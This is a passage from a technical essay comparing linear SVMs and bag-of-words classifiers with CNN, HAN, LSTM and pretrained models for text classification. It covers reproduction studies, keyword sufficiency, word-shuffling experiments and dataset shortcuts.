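On the film reviews, the full CNN has about 320 times as many parameters as the SVM. On Reuters, however, the SVM has six times as many as a CNN with fixed word vectors, because one-vs-rest needs 90 sets of weights. So the parameter count does not explain why the SVM works with little data, a conclusion that Joachims's margin measurements also supported. A better explanation is what the networks have to learn.

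### A one-word filter is a keyword detector

Kim's smallest window was three words, but the equations also allow a window of one. The filter then computes $f(w\cdot x_i+b)$ for each word separately, and max-pooling returns the highest value in the sentence.

In an invented example, each word vector has two numbers: "team" is (1, 0), "match" is (0.6, 0.8), "won" is (0, 1), "bank" is (−1, 0), "lost" is (0, −1) and "the" is (0, 0). The filter is $w$ = (1, 0) with $b$ = −0.6. In "the team won the match", "team" gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, "match" gives 0, and the other words give negative numbers, which $f$ turns into 0. The pooled value is 0.4. In "the bank lost" it is 0. For any document made of these six words, the pooled value is 0.4 if "team" occurs and 0 otherwise.

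The same construction works for any word if all the vectors have length 1 and no two are identical. In that case $w$ is the word's own vector, so this word scores 1 and every other word scores less, and $b$ is minus the highest of the other scores. The output layer multiplies each pooled value by a weight and adds the results, so a network with one such filter per word is exactly a linear classifier on a bag of words that records only whether each word appears. Dumais and colleagues used that representation for their linear SVM, with 300 words per category, the same as the number of filters in Kim's network.

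A three-word filter can also act as a one-word filter if two of its positions are zero and padding extends the ends of the sentence. A two-word filter can detect the bigram "not good" if it holds the vectors for both words and has a threshold that only the two together can pass. HAN can also come close to a linear classifier. If its update gates stay at 1 and its recurrent weights at 0, each annotation depends on a single word. With equal attention weights, the sentence vector is then a plain average of the annotations, and the output layer gives each word something close to a fixed score.

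Both networks can therefore express something like the SVM's strategy, but they have to learn it from the labels. The SVM has its columns before training begins, while a CNN filter starts as 900 to 1,500 random weights with no connection to any word. Each training document changes a filter only through the window with the highest value, and doesn't change it at all if every window's value is 0. The SVM's objective also has a single lowest value, which standard software finds reliably, whereas a network can end training in many different states depending on its random start.

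Unlike a column, a filter can respond to words that never occurred in the training documents, if their vectors are close to those of words that did. With $b$ = −0.5 in the example, the filter for "team" would also give 0.1 for "match", because the two vectors are similar. But the similarity has to suit the task. In word2vec the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", since the two words occur in the same sorts of sentence. After Kim let training adjust the vectors on a sentiment dataset, the neighbours of "bad" became "terrible", "horrible", "lousy" and "stupid".

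Kim's experiments show how much the word vectors contribute. One version of the CNN started with random vectors and learned them from the labels. Another used the word2vec vectors and kept them fixed. The table compares the accuracy of both with that of NBSVM, a linear SVM on words and bigrams that uses naive Bayes estimates to weight its features.

| Task | Sentences | NBSVM | CNN, random vectors | CNN, word2vec vectors |
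|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 10,662 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 81.0 |
| Subjective or objective | 10,000 | 93.2 | 89.6 | 93.0 |
| Product reviews, positive or negative | 3,775 | 81.8 | 79.8 | 84.7 |
| Opinion polarity in news | 10,606 | 86.3 | 83.4 | 89.6 |

When trained only on the labelled sentences, the CNN scored two to nearly four points below the linear model on all four tasks. With word2vec, it beat the linear model on three tasks and narrowly lost on the fourth. On the film reviews, the winning version also had far fewer parameters to train, 0.36 million against 6 million. On a fifth task, sorting questions by type, an SVM that used 60 hand-written rules among its features scored 95.0, higher than every version of the CNN.

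Kim took the linear models' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the models, so small differences in data preparation could account for a point or so of any gap. The network's design also mattered a good deal. On a five-class sentiment task, an earlier network with essentially the same architecture and random word vectors had scored 37.4, and Kim's scored 45.0. Kim attributed the difference to having more filters in several widths. Kim's results were still strong enough that *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) called the CNN a strong contender to replace SVMs and logistic regression as the standard baseline.

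### HAN's results in 2016

Kim's datasets had at most about 12,000 sentences. Yang and colleagues tested HAN on six collections, the smallest of which had 335,018 documents. Five contain reviews, and the network had to predict each writer's star rating. The sixth, Yahoo Answers, has ten topics. The table gives accuracy. Comparing its last two columns shows the effect of attention, because "HAN, equal weights" is the same network with plain averages in place of the attention steps.

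| Dataset | Documents | Best linear baseline | Word-level CNN | HAN, equal weights | HAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp 2013 | 335,018 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| Yelp 2014 | 1,125,457 | 61.8 | 61.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| Yelp 2015 | 1,569,264 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 71.0 |
| IMDB film reviews | 348,415 | 40.9 | 37.6 | 47.8 | 49.4 |
| Yahoo Answers | 1,450,000 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 3,650,000 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 62.9 | 63.6 |

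HAN beat the best SVM by more than eight points on each of the Yelp and IMDB datasets. Attention added only 0.6 to 1.6 points, and most of the gain remained when the network used simple averaging instead. The word-level CNN, based on Kim's design, did no better than the SVM on Yelp and IMDB, even with hundreds of thousands of documents. Yang and colleagues noted that networks without a hierarchical structure had little advantage over traditional methods on these tasks.

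"Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification" reports that HAN's improvement held "regardless of data sizes", but it counts Yelp 2013 and IMDB among its smaller datasets. Yelp 2013 is about 30 times the size of the usual Reuters collection, so the claim doesn't extend to datasets that are small by ordinary standards.

Yang and colleagues did not run any of the baselines themselves. They copied the SVM results from Tang and colleagues (2015) and the logistic regression results from Zhang and colleagues (2015). They tuned HAN on a validation set but could not tune the baselines. In *Um estudo comparativo de redes neurais profundas para classificação automática de texto*, a master's thesis from the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, Resende Cândido (2020) criticises the paper for this and notes that Tang and colleagues gave no information about tuning.

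Copying scores from earlier papers also led HAN's results table to mix two test sets in its Yelp 2015 column. Zhang and colleagues used a balanced selection of 700,000 reviews, where always guessing the same rating would be right 20% of the time. In the collection that Tang and colleagues used, guessing the most common rating is right 36.9% of the time. The mismatch makes the logistic regression and some of the older networks look weaker than they were, but it does not affect the SVM scores, which come from Tang and colleagues. HAN's eight-point lead over the SVM is still too large for missing tuning to explain easily.

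### The 2019 reproduction

In *Rethinking Complex Neural Network Architectures for Document Classification* (2019), Adhikari, Ram and colleagues at the University of Waterloo compared the networks with the linear baselines. They reimplemented Kim's CNN and HAN, tuned them for each dataset, and trained each network five times with different random seeds. All the networks used word2vec vectors.

Their four datasets differ widely in size. Reuters has 10,789 news stories in 90 categories, and AAPD has 55,840 abstracts of scientific papers with 54 subject labels. Documents in both can have more than one label, and the scores are micro-F1. IMDB has 135,669 reviews rated from 1 to 10, and Yelp 2014 has 1,125,386 reviews rated from 1 to 5. Each review has one rating, and the scores are accuracies. For the networks that the group ran, the table gives the mean test score and the standard deviation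 over the five runs.

| Model | Reuters | AAPD | IMDB | Yelp 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 74.8 | 64.9 | 43.4 | 60.9 |
| Linear SVM, TF-IDF | 86.1 | 69.1 | 42.4 | 59.6 |
| Kim's CNN | 80.8 ± 0.3 | 51.4 ± 1.3 | 42.7 ± 0.4 | 66.1 ± 0.6 |
| XML-CNN | 86.2 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.4 | – | – |
| HAN | 85.2 ± 0.6 | 68.0 ± 0.6 | 51.2 ± 0.3 | 67.9 ± 0.1 |
| SGM | 78.8 ± 0.9 | 71.0 (copied) | – | – |
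| LSTM | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 69.6 ± 0.4 | 52.1 ± 0.3 | 68.4 ± 0.1 |
| Regularised LSTM | 87.0 ± 0.5 | 70.5 ± 0.5 | 52.8 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.1 |

XML-CNN enlarges Kim's design to handle documents with several labels. SGM generates a document's labels one after another. Adhikari and colleagues could not reproduce SGM's published score on AAPD, so they copied it from the original paper, which had reported a maximum rather than a mean.

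The linear SVM beat both Kim's CNN and HAN on Reuters and AAPD. It led HAN by about one point on each dataset. That gap is larger than the spread between HAN's runs, but the spread does not reflect how scores would vary with a different test set, so it is safer to treat the two as tied. The SVM led Kim's CNN by 5.3 points on Reuters and 17.7 on AAPD. The AAPD gap probably reflects the CNN's configuration more than convolution itself, since XML-CNN came within half a point of the SVM on the same data.

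HAN beat the linear SVM on the review datasets, by 8.8 points on IMDB and 8.3 on Yelp. These margins are close to those in the 2016 paper, which makes its copied baselines more believable. However, the new HAN scored 1.8 points higher than the published one on IMDB and 2.6 lower on Yelp. Adhikari and colleagues could not find the original split into training and test documents, and their IMDB dataset was much smaller than the 2016 paper's, with 135,669 reviews against 348,415.

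The best network, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), was much simpler. An LSTM is a recurrent network like the GRU, with a separate memory cell. Adhikari and colleagues used a single layer that reads the document in both directions, followed by max-pooling and an output layer, with no attention and no division into sentences. In the regularised version, they applied dropout to the pooled output, removed a random tenth of the words at each step, dropped some of the connections inside the LSTM, and averaged the network's weights during training. This version had the best score on Reuters and IMDB, and beat their own HAN on all four datasets.

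On Reuters, the smallest dataset, regularisation raised the LSTM's score from 84.9 to 87.0, taking it from below the SVM to 0.9 points above it. The regularised LSTM and the SVM tied at 89.1 on the Reuters validation set. On Yelp, which has over a million documents, the same techniques added only 0.3 points.

Adhikari and colleagues tuned the networks but ran the SVM and logistic regression on scikit-learn's default settings, using only word-level TF-IDF features. Zhang and Oles had found that logistic regression and SVMs perform about equally well on text when both are suitably regularised, yet here logistic regression trailed the SVM by 11 points on Reuters. Such a large gap between two similar methods suggests that the default settings lowered the logistic regression scores. They may have lowered the SVM's scores too, especially on rare categories, where adjusting the cut-off for each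 label can help a great deal. The SVM's results on Reuters and AAPD are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

In the reproduction, the SVM did well on the two smaller datasets, which have subject labels, and badly on the two larger ones, which have ratings. Because dataset size and label type vary together, these results cannot show which was responsible. In the group's statistics, AAPD documents average 167 words but only 1.0 sentences, so HAN's sentence level had almost nothing to combine on that dataset.

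### Small collections with significance tests

Resende Cândido's thesis compared a linear SVM with HAN on four smaller collections: 20 Newsgroups (discussion posts), WebKB (university web pages), ACM (computer science articles) and a version of Reuters with 13,327 stories and one label each, so the Reuters scores can't be compared with those above. This time the SVM had the advantage in tuning. The thesis used cross-validation to choose $C$ from seven values between 0.03 and 128 for every training set, but trained HAN with fixed settings for 100 passes through the data.

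| Collection | Documents | SVM micro-F1 | HAN micro-F1 | SVM macro-F1 | HAN macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebKB | 8,199 | 82.4 | 61.5 | 70.6 | 31.2 |
| Reuters | 13,327 | 66.7 | 64.6 | 33.2 | 8.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 18,846 | 90.4 | 67.5 | 90.2 | 66.2 |
| ACM | 24,897 | 78.9 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 50.0 |

The gaps are far wider than in the 2019 reproduction. On Reuters, HAN came within about two points of the linear SVM on micro-F1, but its macro-F1 of 8.1 means it hardly ever recognised the smaller categories. A character-level CNN, which takes letters instead of words as input, had a lower micro-F1 than HAN on three of the four collections.

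Resende Cândido used ten-fold cross-validation and paired t-tests, which check whether the difference between two models is consistent from fold to fold. Running many such tests will produce some "significant" differences by chance, so the Bonferroni correction requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. A separate calculation drew 10,000 random samples from the four differences between the SVM and each network, one per collection. The 95% interval for the SVM's average lead over HAN was 7.4 to 22.2 points on micro-F1 and 18.6 to 35.8 on macro-F1. Neither interval includes zero, but intervals based on four collections are weak evidence about how the models would compare on a fifth.

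HAN scored poorly partly because its settings were fixed. Its learning curves on 20 Newsgroups show heavy overfitting, with test accuracy flat for most of the training, and there was no validation set to show when to stop. On collections of this size, a well-tuned SVM probably beats a well-tuned HAN by between one point, the gap in the 2019 reproduction, and 14.5 points, the average gap in the thesis. One study's tuning favoured HAN and the other's favoured the SVM, but the SVM scored higher on small collections in both.

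The thesis also tests whether learning features from scratch is what hurts the networks. Resende Cândido trained a simple neural network on TF-IDF columns like the SVM's, so it did not have to learn which words to detect. It scored 85.6 on 20 Newsgroups, 18 points above HAN, and beat the SVM on Reuters by four points of micro-F1. The interval for the SVM's average lead over it included zero on both measures. The comparison with HAN is uneven because this network had 80 rounds of random tuning per fold and HAN had none, but the result is what one would expect if the keyword features are the valuable part.

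The same research group published a larger study, *On the cost-effectiveness of neural and non-neural approaches and representations* (Cunha, Mangaravite et al., 2021). Across more than 1,500 measurements, the simplest and least computationally demanding non-neural methods were among the best performers on the smaller datasets. Pretrained models such as BERT did better on the larger ones, but their gains over well-tuned non-neural methods were modest and training took up to 23 times as long. The study also reviewed recent papers on text classification and found that many lacked repeated experiments, tests for statistical significance, or an explanation of how the baselines were tuned.

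*On the Cost-Effectiveness of Stacking of Neural and Non-Neural Methods* (Gomes, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021) provides a check on the thesis's SVM scores. It reports results for a TF-IDF linear SVM on the same four collections, tuned with a different procedure. The micro-F1 scores were within 2.3 points of the thesis's on every collection, and the SVM took between 11 and 38 seconds. Some of the paper's authors also worked on the other two publications, so the three amount to one body of evidence.

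Evidence from outside that group comes from legal document review, where a classifier picks out the documents relevant to a case. *Empirical Comparisons of CNN with Other Learning Algorithms for Text Classification* (2019) summarises 2018 experiments on real legal matters, in which a CNN had better precision and recall than an SVM with large training sets but did worse with smaller ones. *Empirical Study of Deep Learning for Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019) reports that, at 75% recall, the CNN's precision was 82% against the SVM's 78% on one project and 68% against 60% on another. The comparison left out the other two of its four projects because precision on them was abnormally low.

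## When individual words are enough to predict the label

In the 2019 reproduction by Adhikari and colleagues, the linear SVM did well on subject labels and badly on star ratings. Apart from the size of the datasets, one possible reason is that people use different words to write about different subjects, whereas a rating depends more on how the words are combined.

A task is keyword-sufficient if a classifier can predict its labels nearly as well from the word counts as from the full text in order. Write $x$ for a text, $c(x)$ for its word counts and $y$ for its label. The condition is

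$$P(y\mid x)\approx P(y\mid c(x))$$

for nearly all the texts in the collection. Entropy, written $H$ and measured in bits, gives the size of any shortfall. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Word order adds

$$H(Y\mid c(X))-H(Y\mid X)$$

bits per text on average, which is 0 for a perfectly keyword-sufficient task.

The reviews "the food was good, not bad" and "the food was bad, not good" have the same word counts but opposite labels. If both are equally common, the counts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, and word order removes it. If such reviews make up 4% of a collection and word counts determine the label of all the others, word order adds only 0.04 bits per review on average, and a classifier that guesses on that 4% loses two percentage points of accuracy. Whether individual words are enough therefore depends on the collection and its labels. Many English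 sentences depend on word order, but a given collection may contain few of them.

The definition also assumes the best possible use of the word counts, but a linear SVM can only add up a fixed score for each word, so it fails on some tasks that meet the definition.

### Negation, word pairs, sarcasm and short texts

The reviews "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" each contain a different set of words, so their labels do not depend on word order. But no set of word scores classifies all four correctly, because the score of "not" would have to be negative enough to outweigh "good" in "not good" and positive enough to outweigh "bad" in "not bad".

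Adding bigrams solves this. With scores of +1 for "good", −1 for "bad", 0 for "not", −2 for "not good" and +2 for "not bad", the four totals are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Bigrams also separate the two reviews about the food. But a bigram covers only two adjacent words. The bigrams in "not a very good film" are "not a", "a very", "very good" and "good film", and "very good" is usually praise. Linking "not" to "good" takes at least the four-word sequence "not a very good", which may not appear more than once in a small collection.

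Word pairs cause the same problem even without negation. Suppose a bookkeeper marks a customer's file as settled if it contains both "invoice" and "payment", or neither, and as open if it contains only one. If all four combinations are equally common, each word occurs in half of the settled files and half of the open ones, so neither word alone helps predict the label, but the two together determine it. A linear classifier on single words can get at most three of the four combinations right.

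Adding a column for files that contain both words fixes this. With scores of +1 for each word, −2 for the pair and a constant of −0.5, only the open files get a positive total. A bigram column works only if the two words are adjacent, and they are not in "invoice 114, payment of $60". Adding a column for every pair of words, adjacent or not, would take about 176 million columns for the 18,765-word vocabulary of Kim's film reviews. An SVM with curved boundaries can combine words without listing the pairs.

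Keyword sufficiency means only that word counts predict the label as well as the full text does, so a task can meet the definition even when no text classifier can do it. Sarcasm detection can be such a task. "Great, another delay" is sincere from someone who needed more time and sarcastic from a passenger at an airport, but the words and their order are the same in both cases. In other cases the clue is a combination of words, as in "I love waiting three hours at the gate", which pairs a warm verb with an unpleasant situation. A bigram feature for "love waiting" would catch that sentence but not "I just love it when the gate closes early".

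Very short texts contain few words that could indicate the label. Suppose one word in twenty is informative and such words occur independently. A 200-word post almost certainly contains an informative word, but a 10-word question contains at least one only 40% of the time. Bigrams help little, because they combine the same few words into rarer features. Zhang and Lee (2003), in *Question Classification using Support Vector Machines*, trained a linear SVM to sort questions by the kind of answer they ask for. Adding n-grams to single words raised its accuracy from 85.8% to 87.4% with about 5,500 training questions, but lowered it with 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000. The test set had 500 questions, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

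When texts are longer and training data is plentiful, adding bigrams recovers most of the accuracy lost by ignoring word order. *Baseline Needs More Love* (2018) includes published scores for fastText, which averages the vectors of a document's words and applies a linear classifier to the result. All five collections have at least 120,000 training documents. The last column gives the score of a 29-layer convolutional network.

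| Collection | Task | fastText, words only | fastText with bigrams | 29-layer CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | topic | 72.0 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| AG News | topic | 91.5 | 92.5 | 91.3 |
| DBpedia | type of thing described | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| Yelp | positive or negative | 93.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Yelp | one to five stars | 60.4 | 63.9 | 64.3 |

Bigrams added a point or less on the three collections with topic or type labels. On the Yelp reviews they added 1.9 and 3.5 points, enough for a very simple model to match or nearly match a deep network. The word order that matters in these reviews is mostly the order of neighbouring words.

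### Four datasets from the 2025 benchmark

The gap between linear classifiers and smaller pretrained models varied greatly across the 22 datasets in the 2025 benchmark by Cunha and colleagues. The table shows the macro-F1 of a linear classifier and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, on four of them.

| Dataset | What the label is | Documents | Linear classifier | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
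| 20 Newsgroups | newsgroup of a post | 18,846 | 89.8 (SVM) | 86.8 |
| WOS-5736 | field of a scientific abstract | 5,736 | 91.7 (logistic regression) | 90.5 |
| TREC | kind of answer a question asks for | about 6,000 | 68.8 | 95.5 |
| SST1 | sentiment of a film-review sentence, in five grades | about 12,000 | 34.8 | 53.8 |

The linear classifier leads by 1.2 points on WOS-5736 and trails by 26.7 on TREC. The two datasets are almost the same size, so the number of documents cannot be the reason. One difference is the length of the texts. TREC questions average 10 words and SST1 sentences 18, while abstracts and newsgroup posts typically have a hundred or more.

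RoBERTa can use word order, but pretraining also gives it information about words that never occur in the training documents. If the training questions include "What city..." and "What country..." but never "What river...", a linear classifier has no column for "river", while a pretrained model has learned that rivers are places. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that TREC and SST1 need word order and the other two datasets do not.

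### Word order or unseen words

TREC is easier to check, because other researchers have worked on the same kind of question for more than twenty years. The 85.8% that Zhang and Lee reported came from a linear SVM that used only whether each word was present. That is 17 points above the linear score in the 2025 benchmark. The two figures use different measures and different splits of the data, but the measure probably explains little of the gap. For a related SVM with 90.0% accuracy, Zhang and Lee's full table of errors gives a macro-F1 of 89.6.

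The weighting of the words is a more likely reason. Zhang and Lee noted that common words such as "what" and "is" should be neglected when classifying documents but are very important when classifying questions. Document pipelines often delete these words, and TF-IDF gives them little weight even when they are kept. Among 5,500 questions, a word found in half of them has an inverse document frequency of ln 2, or 0.69, while a noun found in only one has ln 5,500, or 8.6. After length normalisation, the rare noun dominates the question's vector, although "who" or "where" may be the word that decides the label. A poor TF-IDF score on questions may therefore be due to the weighting.

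The simplest model in *Baseline Needs More Love* falls between a linear classifier and a network that uses word order. It averages the vectors of a text's words and passes the average to a small neural network. The average ignores word order, but the vectors start from GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from a large body of other text. This model scored 92.2 on TREC, compared with 93.6 for Kim's CNN.

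Replacing word columns with pretrained vectors gained 6.4 points, and using word order gained another 1.4, or seven questions out of 500. The first gain is probably somewhat inflated, since Zhang and Lee left their settings at the defaults and the later experiments did not. Even so, a linear classifier seems to do worse on TREC mostly because it lacks knowledge of words.

On SST1, the same order-free model reached an accuracy of 45.2, the CNN 48.0, and a recurrent network that follows the grammatical structure of each sentence 51.0. Order and structure add three to six points here, much less than the 19-point gap between the linear classifier and RoBERTa. That gap is measured in macro-F1 rather than accuracy, so the comparison is only rough. Sentiment depends on word order more than question type does, but a training set of some 12,000 sentences also leaves out many of the words people use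 to praise or condemn a film.

Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, tested the effect of unseen words directly. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on a whole collection and took the highest-scoring phrases of one to five words for each class as key phrases. Documents that shared a key phrase, directly or through a chain of other documents, formed a cluster. The largest cluster became the training set and the rest became the test set, so no key phrase occurred in both. In artificial intelligence, for example, "reinforcement learning" fell in the training set and "Bayesian networks" in the test set. Most ordinary words still occurred in both.

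The table gives accuracy on an ordinary random split and on the split by key phrases. The LSTM reads the text in both directions.

| Collection | Logistic regression, random | Logistic regression, phrases unseen | LSTM, random | LSTM, phrases unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts, 127 fields | 65.2 | 40.6 | 67.8 | 46.5 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 60.0 | 41.9 | 64.8 | 48.9 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 90.5 | 80.6 | 91.4 | 83.1 |

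Both models did much worse, so the network was also relying on key phrases rather than on the general sense of a document. The loss was greatest on the abstracts, despite their 668,000 training documents, so a large training set does not prevent the loss when new documents use new terms. The network's lead over logistic regression widened from 2.6 points to 5.9 on the abstracts, and by about two points on each set of reviews. Sachan and colleagues had learned the network's word vectors from the unlabelled text of the training and test sets combined, so it had some information about the new phrases. RoBERTa has a similar but larger advantage on TREC.

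The split probably exaggerates the effect of new words because it also separates subfields. For example, a test set on Bayesian networks differs from a training set on reinforcement learning in more than its key phrases. Sachan and colleagues recovered part of the loss by randomly deleting words during training, the most influential ones most often. This raised the LSTM's accuracy with unseen phrases to 49.1% on the abstracts and 52.6% on the five-grade reviews.

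### Shuffling the words

A direct way to measure whether individual words are enough is to shuffle the words in each text and see how far the score falls. Shuffling before training shows what a model can learn without word order, while shuffling only at test time shows how much a trained model depends on it.

*Baseline Needs More Love* trained an LSTM on texts with their words shuffled and tested it on texts in normal order. On Yahoo Answers, its accuracy was 72.9%, against 72.8% for an LSTM trained on normal text. On Yelp reviews, labelled positive or negative, shuffling lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5%, which means a third more errors. The LSTM trained on shuffled text misclassified one review that included "friendly", "nice" and "great" but called the food "just okay, not great". A model that averages word vectors, ignoring their order, scored 93.6% on the same reviews. The agreement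 between two such different models is good evidence that individual words allow an accuracy of about 93.5% on this task.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled only the test texts. They used six yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and three pretrained models: BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. For each model they kept only the examples it had classified correctly, balanced the two classes, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Accuracy before shuffling was therefore 100%, and guessing would give 50%. They rescaled the accuracy after shuffling, $p$, into a word-order sensitivity score,

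$$s=\frac{100-p}{100-50},$$

which is 0 if shuffling changes nothing and 1 if it reduces the model to guessing. The table averages over the three models and ten random shuffles. The middle column is for shuffling blocks of three consecutive words while keeping the order inside each block.

| Task | Accuracy, single words shuffled | Accuracy, three-word blocks shuffled | Sensitivity, single words |
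|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7 | 56.4 | 0.99 |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 75.7 | 85.2 | 0.49 |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 83.2 | 89.0 | 0.34 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 83.9 | 89.4 | 0.32 |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0 | 90.6 | 0.32 |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4 | 95.3 | 0.21 |

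Only the grammar task requires word order, which is a useful check that the shuffling test works. On SST-2, the models kept 84% of their correct answers when single words were shuffled, 88% when pairs were kept intact, and 91% when blocks of three were kept intact. Local word order accounts for part of the loss, as it did for fastText on the Yelp reviews.

Pham and colleagues also estimated that a single word can predict at least 60% of SST-2 labels. They took the sentences that RoBERTa had classified correctly in all five shuffles, found the word that contributed most to each prediction, and looked it up in a dictionary of positive and negative words. When the word was positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it was negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. But selecting sentences this way favors those with strong keywords, and only about 57% of the top words were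 in the dictionary. The 60% estimate is also only 10 points above the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced two-label task.

Another of their experiments is more convincing. They first trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from sentences with two words swapped, then trained it on each task. This made it much more sensitive to word order. Its accuracy on shuffled SST-2 sentences fell from 84.3% to 77.0%, but its accuracy on normal ones barely changed, going from 94.5% to 94.2%. On RTE, where order mattered more to begin with, the extra training raised the average score from 72.2% to 73.2%. Greater sensitivity to word order doesn't help on this sort of sentiment task.

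These results are about GLUE. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) report in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that a variety of other language-understanding tasks do need word order, often more than a model can learn during fine-tuning. They also found that earlier shuffling experiments had left some word-order information in the text. Pretrained models split rarer words into pieces, and the words were shuffled before this splitting, so the pieces of each word stayed in order. Shuffling the pieces instead still left some information, because sentence length and word frequency are related. A linear classifier on single words avoids this problem because its input contains no positions.

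The unit of shuffling matters for newer models too. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, could extract the answers to competition mathematics problems from written reasoning in scrambled order. With the words shuffled, accuracy was between 62% and 90%. With the word pieces shuffled, it was 1.3% for one model and 3.3% for another. Replacing each word with a random one of similar frequency reduced accuracy to between 0% and 2.7%, so the models needed the particular words. This is weak evidence about reasoning itself, because the task is extraction rather than classification and the written reasoning may contain the answer as a single word. The result still shows why a shuffling test should include a control that replaces the words.

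Even with these refinements, a model trained on normal text may fail on text shuffled at test time simply because it looks strange, even where the individual words would have been enough. A low score after shuffling is therefore only weak evidence that word order matters, though a high score is good evidence that individual words are enough. A cleaner experiment is to train and test one copy of a model on shuffled text and another on normal text, then compare their scores. Running a linear classifier with and without bigrams takes less compute and is a useful first check, but it misses order that spans more than two words.

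### Real keywords and shortcuts

A high bag-of-words score can mean that the task is easy because a text's vocabulary reveals its subject. It can also mean that the dataset contains a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only because of how people collected or labelled the texts. Telling these cases apart takes evidence beyond the score.

The simplest check is to read the words with the largest weights. Dumais and colleagues' SVM recognised stories about interest rates from words such as "prime" and "rate", which an editor would also use. The 20 Newsgroups posts contain more suspect clues, because their headers, signatures and quotations from earlier posts can reveal a newsgroup through the names of regular contributors or their universities. In a scikit-learn demonstration on four of the groups, a naive Bayes classifier scored a macro-F1 of 0.88 on the original posts and 0.77 after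 those parts were removed. It still did well without them, so the dataset has both a real keyword signal and a shortcut, and scores from versions cleaned differently are not comparable.

Another check is to give a classifier only a part of the input that should not be enough to predict the label. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one statement (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues independently showed that classifiers could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier was right on about 67% of the SNLI dataset and 53% of the MultiNLI dataset, while guessing would be right about a third of the time on either. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses, and they tended to use negative words such as "nobody" when asked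 for a contradiction. Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on many of them.

*Baseline Needs More Love* reports that an LSTM trained on shuffled text scored 77.7% on SNLI, against 78.0% for normal text. This is weak evidence that inference hardly needs word order, because a classifier that never sees the premise can already get two thirds of the labels right, so much of the 77.7% may come from habits of the crowd workers. Shuffling shows whether word order matters to the labels in a dataset, but it cannot show whether the labels depend on how the premise relates to the hypothesis.

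*Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (Martella, Martella and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 small language models on matching data from sensors and city services to the right entry in a list of standard formats. It also tested TF-IDF without training labels, choosing the format whose name was most similar to the data. A clue like this can be legitimate for one purpose and a shortcut for another. TF-IDF picked the right format for 81.6% of 228 records and took 0.12 milliseconds per record. The language model with the best reported score got 80.0% and took 312 milliseconds. A small neural model that compares meanings rather than exact words got 43.4%.

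TF-IDF did so well because the records nearly contain their own labels. A weather record, for instance, may include the field "type: WeatherObserved", and "WeatherObserved" is the name of the format. That clue is sound if devices follow the standard, and the test records were the standard's own examples. But Martella and colleagues wanted a method for new devices whose makers use their own names, and for that purpose the match between record and label is a shortcut. They accept that language models would be more useful where the names do not overlap.

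The headline figures also make their ranking look more certain than it is. The list of options given to the language models omitted the subjects of 30 of the 228 records, so the models could not get those right. On the remaining 198, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 got both the subject and the format right for 188 records, and only the format right for four more. It therefore got 192 of 228 formats right, or 84.2%, even with those 30 counted as failures. TF-IDF was thousands of times faster than the best language model and came close to its accuracy, but did not beat it.

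Deleting the suspect words measures how much a leak of this kind contributes. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) is a collection of 62,899 documents that language models wrote to order on 21 library subjects. The name of the subject appeared in 23.4% of the documents, compared with 9.0% of passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of digitised books. Bommarito deleted every word belonging to each document's labels and, to control for the shorter length, deleted the same number of random words from a second copy. Averaged over 21 models, macro-F1 fell from 79.8 to 76.4 without the label words but only to 79.7 without the random ones, so the leak contributed only about 3.4 points.

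The most demanding check is to test the classifier on texts from another source. Logistic regression with TF-IDF, trained on SHELF documents, scored 88.0 on SHELF but 31.9 on the Gutenberg passages, where the same method scored 51.0 when trained on other Gutenberg passages. Bommarito found a large gap between two human-written collections as well, so this drop alone doesn't prove that SHELF is flawed. The classifier trained on Gutenberg scored 21.4 on library catalogue records, where one trained on catalogue records scored 55.6. The words that identify a subject in a novel differ from those that identify it in a catalogue, even if neither collection is defective. A large drop on another collection therefore shows that the learned keywords are specific to the training collection. Only a drop after deleting words that should have been irrelevant shows that the dataset gave away the labels.

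## How the number of labelled documents changes the comparison

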